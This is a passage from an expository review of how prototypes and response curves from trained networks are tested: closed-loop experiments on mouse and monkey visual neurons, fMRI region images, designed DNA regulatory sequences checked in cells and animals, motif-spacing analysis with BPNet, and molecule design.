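The digits are the most informative test of the explanations because Narayanan and Bergen made up the labelling rule. Each image had three layers. The first contained an irrelevant digit, and the second or third contained the correct answer, depending on which side of the image the digits were on. The network gave the first layer weights near zero and mostly found the right digits in the right places. But the most frequent top prototype for "8" showed a 2. The network was still right at least 95% of the time for every digit, so an accurate network can have a misleading prototype even when the rule is simple.

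For the Madden-Julian oscillation, the lead of 2.8 percentage points over the ordinary network amounts to about 31 of 1,095 test days. One phase lasts several days, so a few events could account for the lead. The score is much lower than the 73% reported by Barnes and colleagues, but the two are not comparable because the studies used different data, labels and years.

In one correctly classified example of phase 3, the strongest match was with cloud over the Indian Ocean on 30 March 2014. The second strongest was with upper-level winds over the Pacific on a day in phase 4. A network with combined prototypes could not have used evidence from two days and two places in this way. The detail is still coarse, because the encoder reduces a map of 30 degrees of latitude by 260 of longitude to a two-by-five grid of vectors, each representing a region of at least 15 by 52 degrees.

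The land-use task used 13 bands of light and infrared radiation. The best matches for rivers and lakes came mostly from infrared bands, where water is known to stand out, and those for crops came from the red and infrared bands that researchers already use to measure vegetation. The patterns for the oscillation also agreed with earlier descriptions. Narayanan and Bergen take this agreement as evidence that the network reasons sensibly and do not present any of the patterns as a discovery. A prototype would support a discovery only if it suggested a pattern that was not already in the literature, and if that pattern then appeared in data that had not been used for the network or its labels.

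## Prototypes and tuning curves tested on living neurons

When a network predicts that an image will excite a particular neuron, neuroscientists can show the animal that image and measure the response. Climate scientists can compare a prototype of El Niño with past records, but they can't impose it on the Pacific and see what follows.

### How the loop works

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, built such a closed-loop experiment for mice. They studied the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process images. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a later version, which takes two days:

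1. On the first day, an awake mouse sees 5,100 different photographs for half a second each, while a microscope records the activity of thousands of neurons in V1.
2. Overnight, the researchers train an encoding model, a convolutional network with one output for each recorded neuron. The neurons share the early layers, but each has its own final weights. Extra parts of the model allow for eye movements, running and the size of the pupil.
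3. The researchers freeze the model and search for the image with the highest predicted response for a chosen neuron. This prototype is the neuron's *most exciting input*.
4. On the second day, they show the synthetic images and a set of control images to the same mouse and record the same neurons.
5. They compare the measured responses with the predictions and with the responses to the controls.

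A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same photograph, so even a perfect model's predictions would not correlate perfectly with the measurements. Researchers therefore divide a model's correlation by the highest value this variation allows. If a perfect model could reach 0.8 and the actual model reaches 0.56, the normalised correlation is 0.7. Ding and colleagues' models had a median normalised correlation of 0.71 on photographs held back from training, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

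Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, reached an average of 0.56 for 355 neurons in the V1 of monkeys, with only 270 photographs. But they used recordings that another group had published, so they could not show those neurons new images. A model that is accurate on held-back photographs may still be wrong about a synthetic image, which may look unlike any of them. The second day of the loop tests whether the model is right about synthetic images.

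The control images are essential because a high-contrast image might excite almost any neuron in V1. Walker and colleagues compared their images with the best stimuli from linear models, which the textbook description of V1 neurons predicts will be small patches of stripes. According to *Inception in visual cortex*, an earlier version of their article, the network's images excited their target neurons significantly more than the linear models' images did. Many of the network's images also contained more complicated patterns, such as the checkerboards and sharp corners that Fabian Sinz, one of the researchers, mentioned in Medical Xpress (2019).

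Another control tests whether the images are specific to their target neurons by showing each neuron the images made for others. Ding and colleagues did this with 61 neurons in one mouse and found that, on average, neurons responded more to their own images than to the others.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a similar loop to control neurons in macaque monkeys. They recorded from sites in V4, an area that processes shapes and textures of intermediate complexity. In an earlier conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), they described one goal as "stretching" a site's firing rate beyond its natural maximum. Another was to control a population of sites at once, which is harder because an image that excites one site may also excite its neighbours. The synthetic images pushed firing rates beyond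 naturally occurring levels. Bashivan and colleagues call their control of populations unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

The strongest response a neuron gives to natural images depends on how many images the researchers try. When Ding and colleagues ran their model of mouse V1 on 41 million pieces of photographs, only 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, reached 85% of the predicted response to a neuron's most exciting input. A thousand random photographs would usually contain none. If V4 is similar, a synthetic image could easily excite a neuron more than every photograph in an experiment without being far outside the range of natural vision.

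### Searching without an encoding model

Ponce and others introduced a different kind of loop in 2019, in which the measured responses guide the search directly. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) applied it to 128 sites in two macaques, using the same kind of generator as Nguyen and colleagues had used for CaffeNet. The search begins with 30 random codes, which the generator turns into images. The monkey sees these images while an electrode records the site's firing rate. An evolutionary algorithm then proposes new codes that are likely to raise the firing rate, and the cycle repeats.

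Gradient ascent is impossible here because an electrode measures the firing rate for each image, but not how that rate would change with each number in the code. The search therefore needs a new measurement for every image it tries. An encoding model can supply gradients for thousands of neurons overnight, but the search may then find images whose high predicted responses come from the model's errors. Using the neurons' measured responses to guide the search avoids this problem, though the generator still limits which images it can find.

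Rose and colleagues ran about 250 of these experiments. The table gives the share that succeeded by two standards, for monkeys A and B:

| Area | Final images beat the first images | Final images beat the reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Border of V1 and V2 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% |
| V4 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% |

The generator produced the first images at random, so the left column is a weak baseline. The reference images were pictures already known to excite the site. Responses to them fell slightly during the experiments, probably because the neurons adapted to the repeated pictures, while the synthetic images kept changing. A general rise in the neurons' activity therefore can't explain the success of the synthetic images, but the fall also made the reference images easier to beat.

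The prototypes from V1 and V2 often showed colourless contours. Those from the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, had features that resembled faces, bodies and fruit. The search took 16 to 18 generations to reach half the final response in the inferotemporal cortex, compared with 10 to 12 at the border of V1 and V2.

### What a curve adds to the peak

A most exciting input is a single point on a neuron's response function. Take two imaginary neurons that respond to stripes. Let $u$ be the difference between the angle of the stripes and the best angle, and $v$ the difference between their position and the best position, both in convenient units. Suppose the responses are

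$$a_1 = e^{-(u^2 + v^2)}, \qquad a_2 = e^{-(u^2 + 0.01v^2)}.$$

Both neurons have the same prototype, with $u = v = 0$, and the same maximum of 1. A curve along $v$ with the angle fixed at its best value separates them:

| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The first neuron resembles what Hubel and Wiesel called a simple cell, which responds only to stripes at a particular angle and position. The second resembles a complex cell, which responds to stripes at a particular angle even if they move a little, so its response is almost *invariant* to position.

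Researchers can draw these curves because they already suspect that angle and position matter. For a neuron that prefers a checkerboard, they may not know which changes will leave the response unchanged. The small change that most increases a response can also depend on the starting image, as *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports for some retinal cells. The article concludes that no single most exciting stimulus can summarise what such a cell does.

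### Twenty images for one neuron

Ding and colleagues therefore searched for the invariances instead of choosing them in advance. For each neuron, they synthesised 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, while the predicted response to each was at least 85% of the response to the most exciting input. They call these images *varied exciting inputs*. On simulated cells, the method gave the known answers, with near-identical stripes for simple cells and shifted stripes for complex ones.

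Some mouse neurons also had 20 nearly identical images, and a small group behaved like complex cells. But many had images unlike any that researchers had described before. One part of the image kept the same pattern, while the other showed different pieces of a single texture, like patterned cloth sliding behind a hole. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*.

Ding and colleagues first checked the varied images in the mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the most exciting input, compared with a predicted 85%. They describe this as close, though the difference is statistically clear. In a separate experiment with 149 neurons, only 18% of the individual images gave a response detectably below 85%, but the responses were noisy, so many shortfalls would have gone undetected. They calculate that the typical response to a single image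 was 64% to 73%.

They then compared the varied images with several alternatives, also in living mice. The responses are relative to those for the varied images:

| Images shown | Average response |
|---|---|
| Most exciting input with random changes | 55% |
| Natural image patches similar to the most exciting input | 63% |
| One texture, shifted across the whole image | 31% |
| A fixed pattern in one part and a shifted texture in the other | 86% |

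The first two sets were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, yet they excited the neurons much less. The neurons therefore tolerated particular changes rather than changes in general. The last two rows test the two-part rule. Images built from it excited the neurons almost as much as those from the unrestricted search, which is good evidence that the rule captures most of the invariance.

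Most of these tests used neurons with unusually varied images. Ding and colleagues report that a further test on neurons chosen at random from those with reliable and well-predicted responses supported the same findings. They also checked that the mouse could in principle tell the images apart. A simple classifier used the activity of the recorded population to identify which of two varied images the mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

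### The images that excite a neuron least

A curve can also fall below a neuron's resting level. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) studied both ends of the response range. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 from three macaques, which saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. The encoding models were accurate enough for further analysis in 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons.

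For each neuron, they synthesised the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and ranked more than a million natural images by predicted response. All the images had the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, the part of the view to which it responds, so that a blank picture could not be selected as the least exciting image.

The researchers concentrated on neurons that give graded responses to most images, rather than firing only for a few. These neurons are usually active even when the monkey looks at a grey screen, so an image can lower their firing as well as raise it. The images that excited them least had consistent features. In V1 these images often showed stripes at another angle or of another width, and in V4 they showed particular contours, textures or colour combinations.

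To test the predictions on living neurons, Franke and colleagues used natural images that the monkeys had seen but the models had not trained on. For each neuron, they took the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked where the recorded responses to them ranked. For the graded neurons, the response to the first image ranked high and the response to the second fell below the resting level. For neurons that rarely fire, the models could predict which image would produce the strongest response but not which would produce the weakest, since most images leave such neurons near their resting level.

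This supports the models at both ends of the range, but it is not a closed-loop test of the synthetic images. Franke and colleagues checked those images with separately trained models, which also predicted extreme responses to them. This agreement helps to rule out a quirk of one network, but not an error that all the models learned from the same recordings.

They also looked between the two ends. They placed 200,000 natural images on a plane according to their similarity to a neuron's most exciting and least exciting natural images. In V4, the predicted responses of many graded neurons rose smoothly from one corner of the plane to the opposite one. Position on the plane explained 23% of the variation for graded neurons on average, compared with 13% for neurons that rarely fire and 4% or less when random images replaced the two extremes. Both extremes are therefore informative, although more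 than three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. (The theorem on extremes gives no guarantee of such a pattern, so this had to be an empirical finding.)

### Textures, objects and the shape of the peak

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, returned to searches guided by measured responses, this time with two generators at once. DeePSim produces textures that rarely contain whole objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures centred on an object. A site's firing rate guided two separate searches, one with each generator, and the monkey saw the two sets of images in random order. Wang and Ponce kept 154 of these paired experiments, from two macaques. The table shows how often the firing rate rose significantly:

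| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When both searches succeeded in the inferotemporal cortex, the final responses were nearly equal, at 0.821 and 0.820 on a normalised scale. At one site, the search with the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, while the search with the object generator, BigGAN, produced a bird-like animal on grass whose neck had a similar curved edge. If the researchers had used only BigGAN, they might have concluded that the site detects birds.

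Wang and Ponce argue that such sites respond to local features that the two images share. The evidence suggests this, but the effect is small. They estimated which parts of each image were related to the firing rate, then compared these maps between the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and 0.004 for maps from different sites. The timing of the responses also differed in the inferotemporal cortex, where textures produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and objects produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. Averaging over the whole response would have hidden this difference.

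They then measured response curves around the end points of the object searches, in experiments that included two more monkeys. If $z^*$ is the final code, $G$ the generator and $v_i$ a direction in the space of codes, the curve is

$$r(\alpha) = f\big(G(z^* + \alpha v_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the neuron's measured response and $\alpha$ is the distance from the end point. They tried 10 to 20 directions at right angles to one another and adjusted the steps so that the pictures changed by comparable amounts.

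After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, the response varied significantly along 342 of 660 directions. Of these curves, 52% were bell-shaped, usually with a peak near the end point, and 12% were ramps that only rose or only fell. After weaker searches, the response varied significantly along only 103 of 436 directions, and 25% of the curves were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The remaining curves in both groups had other shapes. A ramp through the end point means that a better image lies further along, so the curves can show that a search stopped before the peak, which the prototype alone can't.

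The curves may also help settle a disagreement. Earlier studies had reported ramp-shaped curves for neurons that respond to faces, while Ponce's group had found bell-shaped ones in other experiments. Both reports could be correct, because a bell looks like a ramp if the images cover only one side of it. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the neuron may be invariant to the change, or the measurements may have been too few or too noisy to show an effect.

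### Images for whole brain regions

Researchers usually measure human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement covers many neurons, so a prototype represents a small volume of brain or a whole region.

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested such prototypes in a scanner. They fitted a linear model that predicts fMRI responses from the activations of Inception V3, an image classifier, and used gradient ascent to make images for five brain regions. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person but only one in the other, the fusiform face area, which responds more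 to faces than to other objects. The researchers also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three regions, including the face area, responded significantly more to the images made for them. This is fairly good evidence that the images reflect something people have in common.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a newer and larger model but ran no tests in a brain. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict brain activity had also learned what each region is known to respond to. For seven regions, they used gradient ascent to raise the predicted activity in the target region relative to the rest of the cortex. They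 ran five searches per region and used no generator that could itself have introduced a face.

The images for V1 showed small edges at many angles. The patterns grew larger and more organised through V2 and V3 to V4, which matches what neuroscientists know about these areas. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Each search produced only a still image, but the streaks are plausible because still photographs that imply motion also activate MT in people. The images for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, contained straight parallel lines that looked like neither buildings nor landscapes, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them further.

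The predictions separated some regions well. The image for the face area lowered the predicted activity of the place area, and vice versa. Neighbouring early areas were harder to separate. The image for V3 produced a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179), and the image for V2 had a slightly stronger predicted effect on V1 than on V2.

The strongest image for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, so the exact ratio means little. The image with the highest predicted response was not always the most face-like. Part of the response can come from fine texture, like the speckle in prototypes of image classifiers. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted response rose only to 0.343, while a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture appeared over the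 face.

Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye rather than by response, and in their main figure they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had ever obtained. This improves the illustration but weakens the evidence, because researchers who look for the picture most like a face are more likely to conclude that the model has learned about faces. It would be more convincing to show all the images, unselected, to people who don't know the target regions and ask them to match each image to a region.

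Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, extended the search to short videos, which suit an area like MT better. The videos produced higher predicted responses than their first frames in every region studied, with a much larger gain in MT (0.61) than in the face area (0.14). But the same encoding model guided the search and scored the results. Tang and colleagues present the findings as predictions for future experiments in people.

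### What a successful loop proves

When a neuron responds to a synthetic image as a model predicted, the result strongly supports the model, because the image did not exist when the researchers recorded the training data. If the control images produce weaker responses, the experiment also shows that the details of the synthetic image matter. It does not prove that the neuron's natural role is to detect what the image shows.

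A model can correctly predict what a detector responds to without showing what the detector is for. A good model of a smoke alarm, for example, might predict that steam from a shower sets it off more reliably than a small fire does, even though the alarm is meant to detect fires. Neurons have no designer who could tell us their purpose, and most of their activity comes from images far from the peak of their tuning curves. Wang and Ponce mention that a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

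Ding and colleagues propose that the neurons with two-part images help separate objects from their backgrounds. They ran their model on more than a million pieces of bird photographs in which people had outlined the birds. The pieces with the strongest predicted responses tended to have a bird's outline where the two parts of the neuron's image meet. They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, and 99.1% of the 1,200 modelled neurons preferred a picture with a boundary to one with uniform stripes. These results make the proposal reasonable, but they come from the model and concern what excites the neurons, not how the mouse uses their signals.

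Other kinds of data can help researchers work out what role neurons play. Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with an electron-microscope map of their connections. They found that neurons tended to be more invariant than those that send them signals, which is expected if the cortex builds up invariance in stages. They estimated invariance from a model of that mouse, though they had tested the same modelling procedure on living neurons in three other mice. In monkeys, Rose and colleagues found that their prototypes resembled the parts of natural pictures the animals tended to look at. This links the prototypes to behaviour, but the monkeys may have looked there for reasons unrelated to those neurons. A more direct test of the proposed role in mice would be to silence the two-part neurons while a mouse tries to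 tell an object from its background, and see whether it makes more mistakes than when researchers silence other neurons.

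## Prototypes and response curves for DNA and molecules

Laboratories can make tens of thousands of short DNA sequences to order and measure them all in living cells, so geneticists can test prototypes on a much larger scale than neuroscientists can. But gradient ascent needs changes to work on DNA. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a network usually receives each letter as four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. A small step from A towards C gives (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which isn't a letter, so no laboratory could make it and the network's training data contained nothing like it.

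### Searching through strings of letters

One solution is to optimise the probability of each letter. Every position has four adjustable numbers, one per letter, which the softmax function turns into probabilities, as it does with a classifier's scores.

*Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) adapts activation maximisation to DNA by placing a layer that outputs nucleotide probabilities in front of the trained network. These probabilities can change in small steps, and at the end the user samples real sequences from them.

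However, a network's value for a mixture of letters can differ from its average value for real sequences. Suppose a unit detects the letter A at two positions by computing $\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, the same function as in the runoff example, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the numbers for A at those positions. If the probability of A is 0.4 at both positions, the unit's value and gradient for the mixture are both 0, so the search stalls. Yet 16% of the sequences drawn from these probabilities have A at both positions, which gives the unit a value of 1.

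Linder and Seelig (2021), in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, avoid this with a method called Fast SeqProp, which runs the network on real sequences throughout the search:

1. Rescale the adjustable numbers so that none becomes extreme.
2. Turn them into probabilities.
3. Draw a letter for each position.
4. Run the network on the drawn sequence and compute the gradient of the unit.
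5. Update the adjustable numbers as if this gradient belonged to the probabilities.

The last step is an approximation, because drawing a letter at random has no slope. In the example, about one draw in six has A in both places, and the gradient then raises both probabilities. The rescaling prevents a different kind of stall, in which the search can hardly change a letter that has become almost certain. This stall occurs because the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own adjustable number is $p(1 - p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$.

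Another option is to mutate a sequence step by step. In *simulated annealing*, the computer changes a letter at random and keeps the change if the prediction improves. If the prediction falls by $\Delta$, the computer keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and gradually drops. With a fall of 0.5, this probability is 61% at $T = 1$ and 0.7% at $T = 0.1$, so the search can leave a small peak early on but rarely later. Every input is a real sequence, and the method also works for models without gradients. However, it needs many more model runs because it doesn't use gradients to find promising changes.

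A sequence made of real letters can still be unrealistic. *A primer on model-guided exploration of fitness landscapes for biological sequence design* (2020) says that one drawback of activation maximisation is that it can produce sequences unlike the training data. Users can search over a generator's codes instead of over sequences directly, as with images, or they can make the sequences and measure them.

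### Designed DNA measured in cells

Some stretches of DNA control the activity of a nearby gene through *transcription factors*, proteins that bind to short patterns of letters called *motifs*. In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024) designed such sequences to switch a gene on in only one type of cell, which would be useful in gene therapy. They worked with three human cell lines, derived from blood, liver and nerve cells.

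They first trained a convolutional network on 776,474 sequences, each 200 letters long. The training data came from an experiment that measured how much RNA cells made from a test gene placed next to each sequence. This activity was on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 means a doubling. On chromosomes held back from training, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 with the measurements.

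The search then maximised the gap between the intended cell type and the more active of the other two:

$$a_{\text{target}} - \max(a_{\text{other 1}},\; a_{\text{other 2}}).$$

Gosai and colleagues made 4,000 sequences per cell type with each of Fast SeqProp, simulated annealing and an evolutionary algorithm. The searches strongly favoured certain motifs, so they used Fast SeqProp to make another 15,000 sequences with a penalty on those motifs. For comparison, they took 12,000 human sequences from DNA that is accessible to proteins in the intended cell type, a common sign of regulatory activity. They also ran the network on the whole human genome and took the 12,000 sequences with the best predictions. With 2,157 experimental controls, the library contained 77,157 sequences.

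| Sequences | Number | Specific to the intended cell type | Specific by a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | 36,000 | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| Designed, with favourite motifs penalised | 15,000 | 92.4% | 30.8% |
| Human, chosen by the network | 12,000 | 73.6% | 21.5% |
| Human, chosen by accessibility | 12,000 | 40.6% | 4.7% |

The ordinary standard is lenient. Activity in the intended cell type had to be more than double that in the least active type, and the middle value had to be closer to the lowest than to the highest. A sequence could meet both conditions while being only about 1.4 times as active in the intended type as in the next most active type. The column for the stricter standard is therefore a better guide to how useful the designs might be, and the designed sequences have a larger relative lead in that column.

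The human sequences chosen by the network are the most informative controls. The same network selected them and guided the designs, so the difference between 94.1% and 73.6% shows the gain from searching beyond the human genome. Much of the gain came from lower activity in the other two cell types. Fast SeqProp did best among the search methods, with a measured gap that was on average 0.41 larger than simulated annealing's, or about a third more on a linear scale. Predictions for the whole library were accurate, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, although many of the sequences resembled nothing in the genome.

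Gosai and colleagues also tested six designs in zebrafish embryos, three for the liver and three for nerve cells, and two of the three worked in each group. They had picked these six using the measurements in cells, another network's predictions and their own inspection of the motifs, so unselected designs could succeed much less often. They also found that one of the nerve-cell sequences was active in the cortex of mice. At five weeks of age, they detected the signal in three of six mice with the sequence and in none of five controls.

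Some laboratories also include sequences in the library that they expect to fail. *Antibody complementarity determining region design using high-capacity machine learning* describes a gradient search for part of an antibody, guided by several networks at once. The library of 104,525 sequences included some that the networks predicted would bind poorly. If those had bound as well as the designs, the networks would have failed to distinguish good binders from poor ones, even if the designs bound well.

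### Which parts of a working sequence matter

A design that works confirms the network's prediction for the whole 200-letter sequence, but it doesn't show which letters are responsible. For example, 92.4% of the sequences designed with a penalty on certain motifs were still specific, even though the searches had favoured those motifs so strongly that a reader of the prototypes might have thought them essential. The share that met the stricter standard fell from 54.7% to 30.8%, which suggests that the motifs mainly make the effect stronger.

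Targeted mutations give a more direct answer. For the sequence that worked in mice, Gosai and colleagues used an attribution method to score each letter's contribution to the predicted activity in the nerve-cell line. Two kinds of motif stood out, both known binding sites for families of activating proteins, ETS and CREB. The researchers then measured how single-letter changes along the sequence affected its activity in those cells. The changes with the largest effects fell in the high-scoring regions, so this explanation of the sequence's activity in those cells has good support.

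There is less evidence for why the sequence is inactive in the other two cell types. Attribution scores for those cells pointed to two motifs for a repressing protein, GFI1, but the mutation experiment used only the nerve-cell line. To test this explanation, someone would have to damage the two motifs and see whether the sequence becomes active in blood or liver cells.

Single-letter changes can also miss motifs that substitute for each other. Suppose that a prototype contains two motifs and has an activity of 1. At least three rules would produce this:

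| Rule | Both motifs | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each motif adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either motif is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both motifs are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two motifs is enough to produce a network's prediction, removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* makes this criticism of single-mutation scans and points out that the number of combinations grows very quickly as more mutations are combined. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 possible single changes but 179,100 double ones. Removing whole motifs, separately and together, takes much less computation once an attribution map has suggested where they are.

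Removing a motif shows whether the network's prediction for one sequence depends on it, but the result may differ for another sequence. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, therefore recommend measuring a pattern's average effect across many sequences. For plants, *TSPTFBS 2.0* describes placing each motif at five positions in 1,000 background sequences and averaging the change in the network's prediction. This is close to partial dependence, with the presence of the motif as the input that varies.

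### Varying the distance between two motifs

The same idea gives a response curve if the user inserts two motifs and varies the distance between them. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) did this with a convolutional network called BPNet in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They had mapped where the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. BPNet takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts the strength of each protein's binding signal at every letter.

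BPNet located signal peaks on chromosomes held back from training about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total signal in a region, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats. It is therefore better suited to studying where a protein binds than how much of it binds in a region.

To measure how motif B affects binding at motif A, Avsec and colleagues generated random background sequences and averaged BPNet's predictions over 128 of them in each of four situations:

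- $h_A$: motif A alone, in the centre;
- $h_B$: motif B alone, at distance $d$ from the centre;
- $h_{AB}$: both motifs;
- $h_\varnothing$: neither motif.

Each $h$ is the height of the predicted signal for the protein that binds motif A, measured where that signal peaks when A is alone. The response curve is

$$F(d) = \frac{h_{AB} - (h_B - h_\varnothing)}{h_A}$$

for distances up to 160 letters. The term in brackets removes the signal that B produces at this position without any help from A. For example, if $h_\varnothing = 1$, $h_A = 10$, $h_B = 3$ and $h_{AB} = 18$, then $F$ is (18 − 2)/10 = 1.6, so B raises the binding at A by 60%. Subtracting 1 from $F$ gives

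$$F - 1 = \frac{h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_\varnothing}{h_A},$$

whose numerator is the same kind of difference that accumulated local effects use for two inputs. If the effects of the motifs simply add up, $F$ is 1. If they multiply, $h_{AB}$ is 30 in the example and $F$ is 2.8, although on a logarithmic scale there would be no interaction. The shape of the curve is therefore more informative than its distance from 1.

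The curves for Nanog rose and fell repeatedly with distance. A nearby Sox2 motif or second Nanog motif raised the predicted binding of Nanog, much more at some distances than at others. From the attribution scores around Nanog motifs, Avsec and colleagues estimated the period at about 10.5 letters, which is roughly one full turn of the DNA helix, so motifs that far apart face the same side of the molecule. The effect was strongest when the motifs were less than 35 letters apart.

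The effect of Sox2 on Nanog was also one-way, since adding a Nanog motif did not raise the predicted binding of Sox2. A combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 increased the predicted binding of other proteins up to about 150 letters away. This is about the length of DNA wound around a *nucleosome*, a protein spool that packs DNA in the cell, so Avsec and colleagues suggest that Oct4 and Sox2 loosen the packing and make room for other proteins.

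Random DNA is an unrealistic input for BPNet, which was trained only on regions where at least one of the proteins binds. Avsec and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on real genomic sequences containing both motifs, replacing one motif with random letters. The effects were smaller, perhaps because motifs in the genome are often weaker than the ideal ones in the synthetic test, but they had the same directions and depended on distance in a very similar way.

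They also found the period in the genome, where Nanog motifs tend to lie a multiple of about 10.5 letters apart. This evidence is only partly independent, because they located the motifs using BPNet's attribution scores. The measured binding signal also tended to be higher at those distances. *MEPP* provides an outside check. It applied a different method to other binding data from mouse stem cells and found Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs with a period of about 10 letters.

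Counting the distances between motifs in the genome would have been a poor substitute for the response curve. Of the most common exact distances, 83% came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies inherited these distances from a shared ancestor, so the distances are little evidence of whether the spacing helps proteins to bind.

### The genome-editing test

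Avsec and colleagues then used CRISPR, a genome-editing technique, to test the predictions in living cells. They chose one region with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding, and damaged one motif at a time by changing a few letters. For each motif, they grew three separate lines of edited cells.

Damaging the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 binding there and almost all nearby Nanog binding, and weakened Nanog binding at the Nanog motif. Damaging the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but reduced the periodic Nanog binding around it. BPNet had predicted all of this. The one-way effect of Sox2 on Nanog is therefore well supported at this place in the genome.

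However, the test did not change the distance between the motifs, so it gives no direct evidence for the rise and fall of the curve. The motifs were also about 120 letters apart, well beyond the range where the curve is strongest. A direct test would insert five letters between two motifs that start close together, turning them to opposite sides of the helix. Nanog binding should fall, then partly recover if ten or eleven letters are inserted instead.

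Such an experiment still wouldn't explain the period. Avsec and colleagues mention that Nanog may bind more easily when it can touch a partner on the same side of the DNA. Alternatively, Nanog may bind DNA wound around a nucleosome, where only one side is exposed. BPNet receives only the DNA sequence and would predict the same curve in either case.

Other pairs of motifs have stricter rules. *ChromBPNet* describes a related network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins. When motifs for the proteins FOS and TEAD were at specific distances and orientations, their predicted combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Nanog's preference is less strict, since other distances reduce the benefit but don't eliminate it.

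### Molecules and porous crystals

Chemists can write molecules as strings too, but most changes to an ordinary chemical formula would make it invalid. Many searches therefore use SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule. *Inverse design of metal-organic frameworks using deep dreaming approaches* (Cleeton and Sarkisov, 2025) used a variant of SELFIES to design metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide. These crystals consist of metal-containing nodes joined by organic molecules called linkers. The search changed only the linker.

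They dealt with the problem of intermediate values by training the network on blurred symbols before the search began. As in DNA, each symbol is a list of zeros with a single 1, and they gradually replaced the zeros with random numbers between 0 and 0.6 while the network learned. Blurring made the network's predictions less accurate, so they used a second network, trained on clean strings, to evaluate the finished linkers.

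One search to increase the share of empty space in a crystal raised it from 0.37 to 0.83, mostly by lengthening the linker. In 40 searches from the same linker with different random noise, the final molecules varied, but the examples shown all had more room between the nodes. Some gained rings of atoms, while in another a small ring opened into a longer chain. When Cleeton and Sarkisov searched for a low heat capacity per gram, the searches added heavy atoms such as bromine and sulphur. This makes sense because a gram of heavier atoms contains fewer atoms to vibrate.

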